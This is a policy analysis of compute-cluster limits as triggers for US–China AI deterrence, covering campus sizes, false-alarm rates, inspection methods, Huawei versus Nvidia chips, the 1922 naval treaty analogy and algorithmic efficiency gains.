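A state that looks for large clusters will mostly find commercial projects. In 2026 Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SpaceX, which now includes xAI, may spend another $88 billion. The total could reach $828 billion, not far below the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence each year.

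Some of this money has little to do with AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) attributes about $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter to its cloud division. The plans also change quickly. In January, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend at least $640 billion between them in 2026, and by October they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. A foreign analyst who treated the January figure as the normal level of commercial building would have had to explain about $80 billion of extra spending.

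The companies attribute their data-centre construction to customer demand. Amazon told investors that businesses buying AI services also buy more ordinary computing and storage, and Meta said that its AI agent, Muse, takes a great deal of computing to run. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence and found none in Amazon's or Google's remarks. This doesn't rule out a secret project, since a company wouldn't tell its investors about one.

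### The largest campuses

These were the five largest campuses by computing power in Epoch AI's database in late November 2026:

| Campus | Owner of the chips | Listed users | IT power | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 20 days |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 29 days |
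| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 36 days |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 38 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 38 days |

Any of the five could in principle pass 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest training limit in the published proposals, in under six weeks. Larger ones are coming, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028, nearly twice the current capacity of Colossus 2.

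Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. The estimate is based on only ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI varied its data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1. The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

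### How long a fixed limit would last

Suppose two governments want to leave commerce alone, so they set a cluster limit well above anything that companies have built. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, the limit will last for:

months = 7 × log₂(limit ÷ current record)

A limit at twice the record lasts seven months, and one at ten times the record lasts 23 months. With the faster and slower growth rates, the higher limit could last from 17 to 33 months.

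Commercial sites would soon have crossed a fixed limit on cluster size set in 2024. In September of that year, xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis held the record with 100,000 H100-equivalents. If governments had set a limit of 200,000 that month, Colossus 1 would have reached it the following February. By the end of May 2026, 13 campuses in Epoch AI's table had reached it, all of them commercial. Four of the 13 were within about 10% of the limit, which is within the margin of error of Epoch AI's estimates, so a rival could not have been sure how many had crossed it. A limit of a million would have lasted longer, but two campuses were above it by late November 2026, less than 27 months after September 2024.

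OpenAI's growth shows how demand from customers alone can push a company past such a threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. In 2025 it used about half of its computing for research and half to serve its roughly one billion users. At that split, serving users would take about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice OpenAI's total a year earlier. The chips were spread over several sites, but the demand gave OpenAI's suppliers a good reason to build very large ones.

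Companies could not easily keep their clusters below a newly announced limit. The largest sites take nearly two years to go from empty land to operation, and companies sign contracts long before the sites are finished. According to Fitzgerald, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases at the end of September 2026. A government that threatened to attack clusters above a certain size would be threatening some that companies had already partly paid for.

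A pause in growth could also lead governments to believe wrongly that a threat had worked. Epoch AI expects no campus to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but projects that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents that November. A limit of 3 million announced today would probably hold for almost a year even if nobody feared the threat behind it.

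### Misreading a rival

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, describes two mistakes a watching state could make. In his example of a false positive, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. Washington carries out its sabotage plans, and China retaliates. In his example of a false negative, American spies miss something important, such as a powerful new design for AI models, and China gets superintelligence first.

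China already has cloud sites that could be misread this way. Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents by January 2026, more than the largest site in the world had in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 by early 2028. Both companies sell cloud services. If the American limit were 100,000, analysts in Washington would have to decide whether each site was really a commercial cloud site.

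Lowering a compute limit reduces false negatives but produces more false positives. No limit catches the new design in Arnold's second example, because it might run on hardware that looks ordinary. He points to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Arnold wants intelligence agencies to track algorithms, model designs and efficient ways of learning from data as closely as they track chips. That is sensible advice, but algorithms and methods are much harder to observe from abroad than a data centre.

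Arnold worries more about how a state will act on uncertain evidence. If a rival seems close to a breakthrough, waiting may bring better information but risks defeat. A frightened government could decide that even a mistaken attack would be less harmful than permanent domination by its rival. The rival can foresee this and may strike first.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, similarly warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack prematurely. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also think that neither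 the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States would still spy on each other, misjudge what they found and consider attacking, but without agreed steps of escalation or inspections to slow them down. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work.

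This is a fair defence of MAIM as a whole, since the critics rarely compare it with an unmanaged race, but it is a weaker defence of a compute trigger. A state that has made no promises can ignore a large new campus. One that had promised to respond at 200,000 H100-equivalents would have faced 13 commercial campuses above that threshold by May 2026, and each one it ignored would have made its threat less believable. Hendrycks and Khoja's preferred line, fully automated AI research, avoids this problem because a company can build a huge campus without crossing it.

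Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, in which case no single campus would mark the moment of danger. He proposes instead that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, improve their intelligence gathering and make themselves harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over restricting AI progress. But Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities. If a rival still relied on a compute trigger, a half-hidden commercial site would look much more suspicious than an open one.

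### How rare dangers produce false alarms

Even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there are 200 large campuses in the world, and 2 of them house a project that a rival would be right to stop. An intelligence service has a test that flags 90% of dangerous campuses but also flags 10% of harmless ones:

dangerous campuses flagged = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

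harmless campuses flagged = 198 × 0.1 = 19.8

The service gets about 22 alarms, of which fewer than 2 are correct, so a flagged campus has only about an 8% chance of being dangerous. A state that attacked every flagged campus would hit about 20 harmless sites.

The figure of 200 is a rough guess based on Epoch AI's database, which covers 99 sites and just under half of the world's AI computing power. The number of dangerous campuses is unknown, but it is probably a small share of the total. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power doesn't go to the frontier developers. Its estimates for the five leading developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 30% of all those sold by then, and much of that computing power was used to serve customers.

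| Illustrative case | Dangerous campuses flagged | Harmless campuses flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 campuses, one test | 1.8 | 19.8 | 8% |
| 400 campuses, one test | 1.8 | 39.8 | 4% |
| 200 campuses, false-alarm rate of 1% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 48% |
| 200 campuses, two independent tests, both positive | 1.6 | 2.0 | 45% |

If commercial building doubles the number of campuses and the number of dangerous ones stays the same, an alarm is about half as likely to indicate a dangerous campus. Requiring a second positive test makes alarms much more reliable if the two tests make different mistakes, but it catches only 81% of dangerous campuses. Heavy cooling and high power use are both signs of a big data centre, so a cloud campus that sets off one alarm will probably set off the other.

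A limit based on size alone would do worse than any case in the table. If all 200 campuses were above it, they would all set off the alarm, and 99% of the alarms would be false. To get the false-alarm rate down to 10%, the service would already need evidence about what was happening inside the campuses.

### Telling customers from training runs

A rival can gather some of that evidence without permission. Baker and colleagues describe six main ways of checking compliance with AI rules, and national intelligence is the only one they say may be feasible for a state acting alone. Intelligence agencies can recruit staff, hack computers and intercept messages. They can also compare a campus with the business that supposedly pays for it. A campus with no known customers deserves more scrutiny than one built for OpenAI, whose billion users are a plausible reason for an enormous amount of computing.

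Internet traffic is only slightly more useful. Traffic to a site that serves the public should rise and fall as its users wake and sleep, but a customer may rent thousands of chips for a long job that needs little outside communication. A developer can also train a model by having it generate huge numbers of practice answers, which looks much like serving customers, even to an observer inside the building.

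Better evidence requires the host state's consent, because somebody has to install equipment or enter the site. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking that the declared uses of AI chips are true and checking that there are no undeclared ones. For the declared uses, an operator would report which models, data and code it had run. Inspectors could then compare that report with several kinds of evidence:

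- Network taps copy the data that chips send one another, so that a secure computer can look for signs of other work.
- Power sensors estimate how much computing the site has done, and trusted computers rerun part of the declared work to see whether the amounts agree.
- Security features built into the chips keep records of what they have run.
- Interviews with staff may bring out contradictions.

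Engineers could add taps and sensors to existing chips, whereas built-in features might require replacing the chips. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all of these technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress on them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation, and how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A plain electricity meter would provide little evidence, because AI data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity, allowing for idle time and maintenance.

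Even a thorough inspection can go out of date quickly, because a campus can switch uses. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, a competitor, as the user. OpenAI put a larger share of its computing into research in 2024 than in 2025. Once the code and data are ready, an operator can switch a campus from serving customers to training a model by loading different software, without any new construction that a satellite could photograph. Colossus 2 could then perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two days and 10²⁷ in 20, so inspectors who came once a month could miss the whole run. With reliable records, they would discover it at their next visit, but too late to stop the rival from getting the model.

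### Asking before acting

Crossing a size limit is very weak evidence, which is a good argument for making the first response mild. The watching state would ask what the campus was for, then ask to inspect it, and would consider sabotage only if the answers were unsatisfactory. Questions about a harmless campus would annoy the operator and take up some of its time, but attacking one could start a war. In the illustrative example, a government could ask about all 22 flagged campuses without doing much harm.

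The answers would serve as the second test. A refusal to answer would also be informative. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could count refusal as a violation in itself, and compare this with nuclear non-proliferation, where a state that won't cooperate can be presumed to be hiding something. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that a rival that rejected talks and transparency even after mild sabotage would have amply confirmed its hostile intentions.

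Innocent operators may also refuse an inspection, for instance to protect trade secrets or because the armed forces are among their customers. Suppose, in the example, that every dangerous campus refuses and so do 20% of the harmless ones that were flagged. About 1.8 dangerous campuses and 4 harmless ones would then refuse, so a refusal raises the chance that a campus is dangerous from 8% to 31%. This would justify more pressure and closer spying, but it is poor grounds for a missile strike.

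The obvious objection is that asking questions uses up the warning time the trigger was supposed to provide. How serious this is depends on what prompts the questions. If they start only when a training run passes a FLOP limit, a large campus could finish the run before diplomats had agreed on a date for the visit. If they start when a company begins building, there is much more time. Construction at Abilene took 16 months, so a rival that needed three months to notice the site and another six to get answers and access would still have had seven months before any chips were running. It would have less warning if an existing campus crossed the limit by replacing its old chips with new ones indoors.

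A dishonest state could also drag out the talks while it finished building. The other side could reduce this risk by announcing deadlines in advance for an answer and a visit, with the mildest forms of sabotage to follow if they were missed. The deadlines would have to fall well before the chips were due to start running. Inspectors would also need to stay or return often, since a campus that passed its first inspection could switch to different work the next day.

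Arnold fears a breakthrough so fast that any delay would be fatal, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days. Even sabotage would probably come too late then, unless the state attacked as soon as a campus crossed the limit. In the example, it would be acting on odds of about 1 in 12, or 1 in 100 if size was its only evidence. If the process takes months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a state usually has time to ask before attacking. The hardest cases are in between, when a run takes weeks but arranging an inspection takes months. The two governments would then need to have agreed on access before any campus crossed the limit.

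The United States would find a shared limit on campus size more intrusive than China would. All five of the largest campuses are American, and Epoch AI tracks 15 sites in Texas alone, so China would ask most of the questions.

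## Unequal American and Chinese chips and the fairness of fixed limits

The United States has the largest AI sites and better chips than China. A limit of 100,000 chips or 100 megawatts would therefore let an American cluster do much more computing than a Chinese one. The two governments would have to argue about the limit's unit as well as its number.

### Huawei's and Nvidia's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its best chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. This year's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor, and the 950DT is the one with faster memory. Nvidia's nearest counterpart is the B300, from its Blackwell generation. The table draws on Epoch AI's comparison of the two companies and its data on sites that use their chips.

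| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in H100-equivalents | 0.76 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| FP4 speed, trillion operations per second | not supported | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.2 | 4 | 8 |
| IT power per chip, including servers and networking | 1.5 kW | 1.8 kW (projected) | 2.1 kW |

*Memory bandwidth* is the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. The power figures are the IT power of two sites, Huawei's Horinger and SpaceX's Colossus 2, divided by the number of chips at each. The 950DT's figure is for a building that Huawei has not finished.

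Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 950 is slower than the 910C, the chip it replaces. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the processor so that more of them would be free of defects. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. American export controls keep SMIC from buying the best chipmaking machines. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next chip.

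Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. In H100-equivalents, the ratio is one to 26, or 880,000 against 23 million. A simple count of chips therefore makes China look much stronger than it is. Wallstreetcn's *华为“韬定律”新进展* reports that about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, 41% of them from Chinese makers. The number of cards shipped is more than twice the 1.8 million H100-equivalents estimated for China's entire stock at the end of that year, presumably because many of the cards are slow.

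Nvidia is already selling the B300's successor, Rubin, in racks of 72 chips. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 of these racks a month. Epoch AI's figures imply that a Rubin chip performs about 35,000 trillion FP4 operations per second. One month's racks would then perform more FP4 operations per second than all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make this year.

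Nvidia's Rubin chip is about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in FP4. Huawei said in September that the Ascend 960DT, with double the 950's performance, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early. Rubin would be about nine times as fast as that chip. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

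Total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules and MIRI's draft treaty, is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Epoch AI's simpler measure, the H100-equivalent, divides a chip's FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. For chips that do not natively support FP8, such as the 910C, it compares FP16 speeds instead.

Most chips get the same rating in FP4 as in FP8, because they run twice as fast in FP4 but each operation counts half as much. The B300 runs nearly three times as fast in FP4, so it counts as 2.5 H100s by its FP8 speed but 3.4 by its FP4 speed. If two governments capped clusters by total processing performance and rated each chip in its best format, the United States could have about 27% fewer B300s than under an FP8 rating. China could have the same number of 950s under either rating, because that chip's rating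 is the same in both formats.

Neither measure includes memory, which matters most for running a finished model. Training does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data, but generating an answer requires reading the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. The B300 is five times as fast as the 950DT in 8-bit arithmetic but has only twice the memory bandwidth. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips may offer equal bandwidth per dollar. H100-equivalents therefore understate how well China can run AI systems. This is a serious gap in a trigger meant to deter automated AI research, which depends heavily on running finished models.

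Networking is harder to compare. Nvidia connects 72 Blackwell chips so that any two can exchange data at full speed, but the rate per chip drops to a ninth once data leaves the rack. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384, and it plans systems of up to 8,192 chips this year and 15,488 in late 2027. In systems with thousands of chips, however, distant chips have to share connections that may become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much congestion slows these systems.

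Software can affect speed as much as the chip does. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 *tokens* (the pieces of text that models read and write) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. That difference is nearly fivefold, about the same as the gap in 8-bit speed between the B300 and the 950DT. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and buggy.

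DeepSeek's experience supports this. The company tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. According to McGuire, its researchers also concluded that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with 76% on paper. The software may have improved since then. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

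A cluster of weaker chips also has more parts that can break. Matching 100,000 B300s takes about 500,000 950DTs. If each chip fails once in five years on average, the American cluster would lose a chip every 26 minutes and the Chinese one every five minutes, and a training run that used all the chips would have to recover each time. The connections between chips add to the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales* reports 6,912 optical transceivers in a single CloudMatrix 384, whereas Nvidia's racks use copper cables.

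### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how far power and computing can diverge. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied it for Epoch AI using satellite images. They excluded one of its three zones because the buildings there had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, which left four buildings. They concluded that three of the four were running, partly because the images showed vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghost images of fan blades, a sign that the fans were turning.

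They then estimated the chips from Huawei's sales at the time each building opened, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August. Yet Horinger's working buildings have 170 MW of IT power, 18% of the 946 MW at Colossus 2. (Colossus 2 has since grown, which lowers the shares to about 5.5% and 14%.)

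Each megawatt therefore supports about 1,175 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 and 476 at Horinger, a ratio of 2.5. Hardware comparisons give similar results. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* found the CloudMatrix 384 about 2.3 times less efficient than Nvidia's Blackwell rack, and *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) put the difference at 2.6 times. These comparisons only weakly confirm the ratio, because Epoch AI uses the chips' known efficiency in its estimates for both sites.

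The gap between the two countries also depends on whether it is measured in power or chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in the United States and just over 24 in China, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. But the American lead in AI chips was about eight to one at the end of 2025. The unit can even change the ranking of American sites. In early November, Epoch AI listed Amazon's New Carlisle campus as the largest by power, although Colossus 2 had about a third more computing capacity.

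### One limit in three units

Suppose the two governments agree to limit every cluster and must choose a limit of 100,000 chips, 100 MW of IT power or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in FP16. The United States fills its cluster with B300s and China with 910Cs, which are faster than 950s in FP16. Each side then trains one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Limit | FLOP with B300s | FLOP with 910Cs | American advantage | Cut at Colossus 2 | Cut at Horinger |
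|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 to 1 | 77% of chips | 12% of chips |
| 100 MW | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 to 1 | 89% of power | 41% of power |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1 to 1 | 91% of speed | none |

In the top row, 100,000 B300s equal 250,000 H100s. Multiplying that number by 989 trillion operations per second, by 0.4 and by the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days gives 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last two columns apply the limits to the two real sites, using the August figures for Colossus 2, which then had about 440,000 chips.

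Colossus 2 would have to shrink drastically under all three limits. Horinger would have to remove about one chip in eight under the first limit and two-fifths of its power under the second, but it already meets the third. Beijing would prefer a limit in FLOP/s, and Washington one in chips. Even the FLOP/s limit is only nominally equal. If the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100 rather than 76%, the Chinese cluster would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

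The limit that treats the two sides most equally is harder to check than one in megawatts, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside. The likely range for Horinger, 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, spans the limit of about 101,000, so American analysts could not be sure that the site complied. They could be fairly confident that it exceeded a power limit.

The agreement would also have to specify whether a limit in megawatts applies to the whole facility or only to its computers. A limit of 100 MW on the whole facility would leave only 71 to 83 MW for the computers, at the overheads Epoch AI usually assumes.

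### Why a power limit loosens

Chips are getting more efficient, so a fixed power limit allows more computing each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, the computing power of 100 MW of American chips would grow from about 118,000 H100-equivalents to about 500,000 in five years. To keep computing power constant, the governments would have to lower the power limit by a quarter every year.

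Efficiency may improve faster with the newest chips. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, reports that Nvidia also claims ten times as many tokens per megawatt. The second figure is for running models rather than training them, and both come from the company selling the chips. If the 5.4-fold gain held for training, the American advantage under the 100 MW limit would rise from 2.5 times to about 13 times.

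Chinese sites may not gain computing power per megawatt as American ones do. Epoch AI projects that Horinger's next building, filled with Ascend 950s, will add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 270 per megawatt, compared with 480 in the earlier buildings. Over the next year or two, the same power limit could therefore loosen for the United States while tightening for China.

Part of this decline is due to the unit of measurement, because Epoch AI rates the 950 by its FP8 speed, about 1,000 trillion operations per second, but rates the 910C by its FP16 speed, about 750 trillion. A developer that can train in FP8 would get slightly more operations per watt from the newer 950 than from the 910C.

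### Who would give up more

States can deter each other without equal limits. Washington could threaten to act against any Chinese cluster above 200,000 H100-equivalents while running larger ones itself, and Beijing could set a different threshold for the United States. But China would gain more by defying a threshold that seemed designed to keep it behind, and a written agreement on limits would need both governments' consent.

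An equal absolute limit would constrain the leading country first. A ceiling of a million H100-equivalents per campus would immediately affect two American sites, while Horinger, among the largest AI sites in China, would still be far below it in early 2028. American negotiators could fairly object that the sacrifice was one-sided, because American companies would have to give up hardware they had already bought and Chinese companies would give up only distant plans.

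Chinese negotiators could reasonably object that a limit near today's largest sites would stop the leader from pulling further ahead at any one site but let it keep everything it has already built and trained. The American chip stock at the end of 2025 would fill 15 clusters of a million H100-equivalents each, while China's would fill one, with some left over. Freezing both national stocks would lock in the American lead of roughly eight to one. Beijing could add that American export controls caused part of that gap, so a freeze would make their effect permanent.

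A fixed limit on China alone would widen its gap with the United States. CNAS notes that American computing power has historically tripled each year, so a fixed allowance for China would be a shrinking share of the American total. A ratio avoids that problem but makes the inequality explicit. Moolenaar's caps of 10% and then 5% are proposed American export rules, which would not need China's agreement, though a treaty with the same ratio would.

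In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will refuse any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to get an agreement that binds both countries. The threat has some force while Huawei remains years behind, but it also gives Beijing another reason to make its own chips, and it weakens as China makes more of them.

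Official Chinese statements support the first half of this argument. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, holds that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Neither statement discusses compute limits, but it would be awkward for Beijing to sign a treaty that gave it a tenth of America's chips. Huawei's ambitions also support this half of the argument. Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, told new employees in September that the company's goal in computing was to "become Nvidia", according to Wallstreetcn.

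However, a government may settle for less than its public principles call for. Japan accepted an inferior naval ratio in 1922 after insisting on a better one.

### The naval ratios of 1922

Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. The treaty excluded fuel from a ship's tonnage, so a navy operating over long distances was not penalised for carrying more of it. A compute treaty could similarly set its limits in FLOP/s so that China is not penalised for its less efficient chips.

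Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure rather than 60%, but American codebreakers read its delegation's instructions and learned that Japan would accept less. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made it hard for either to fight near Japan. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, believed that Japan would lose a shipbuilding race against the much richer United States, so 60% was better than he could expect without a treaty.

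Moolenaar's 10% limit would not offer China such a bargain, since China already has close to that much. An unequal treaty would be more attractive to China if it let China catch up part of the way, or if Washington eased its export controls in exchange, as it gave up fortifications in 1922.

Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio. A treaty in 1930 extended limits to cruisers and other ships on somewhat better terms for Japan, but it caused a political crisis in Tokyo. That November a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of his wounds. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It then demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every navy. The United States and Britain refused because they had to spread their fleets over several oceans, so an equal Japanese fleet would have been stronger than theirs in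 the western Pacific. Japan walked out of the talks in January 1936 and the following year began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

The treaty failed partly because of its unequal ratio, which gave opponents a grievance that was easy to explain to the public. Japan had also invaded Manchuria, and its armed forces had gained power over civilian governments. A country could not quickly escape the treaty's limits, because it had to give two years' notice before leaving and battleships took years to build. At the recent pace of construction, the computing power of the world's largest AI campus would grow about elevenfold during a two-year notice period.

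## How better algorithms lower the computing needed

Developers keep finding better model designs, cleaner training data and better training settings, which let them get the same results from fewer operations. A limit set in FLOP doesn't adjust for these gains, so over time a state can build better AI without crossing it.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If it rises by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed capability needs:

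compute needed = original compute ÷ gᵗ

Suppose a government fears a model that would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, and better algorithms divide the computing needed by g = 3 each year. The same model would take 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a year from now and 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three years.

*Effective compute* is the actual compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If g is 3, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP two years from now would have an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, measured against today's algorithms. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early calculation of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The largest AI experiments used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, and algorithms had become about 25 times as efficient, so effective compute had grown about 7.5 million-fold. The 25-fold gain was measured in image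 recognition, and Hernandez and Brown were unsure how well it represented AI in general.

### The estimate of threefold a year

Most writers on compute limits put g at about 3, a figure that goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models and used the 231 with enough published detail, which dated from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well the models predicted the next word in standard collections of text, using a formula that relates a model's errors to its size and its training data:

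loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The effective quantities are the real ones multiplied by factors that grow every year. If a 2022 model predicts better than a 2018 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the difference is attributed to progress in algorithms. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so multiplying the two growth factors gives g.

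Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g, the yearly improvement factor, about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Nearly all of today's language models use the *transformer*, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimated that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (range 3.3 to 45.7), equal to about two years of average progress.

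The estimate covers only pretraining, and it can't separate better algorithms from better data. It also implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but no comparison between models in the data shows a gain that large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also by Anson Ho, concedes the more serious problem that the formula treats all developers at a given date as equally good, which they clearly aren't. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

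### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues inferred progress from other people's models, whereas Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured it experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than half. All the changes they tested on the transformer and its predecessor, combined, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so an analyst who combines published savings this way will overestimate the total.

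The bigger gains depended on the size of the training run. Before the transformer, the leading design was the LSTM, a network that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers. A later correction to the balance between model size and data brought a further 3.7-fold gain. Measured in logarithms, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The total was 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year.

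The largest models tested had about 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. But the finding means that g depends on the design used as the baseline. *Mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, have improved by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Their advantage over ordinary transformers has stayed at about twofold, so g on that baseline is zero. A high g measured against an obsolete design is therefore weak evidence of how quickly developers will improve on today's methods.

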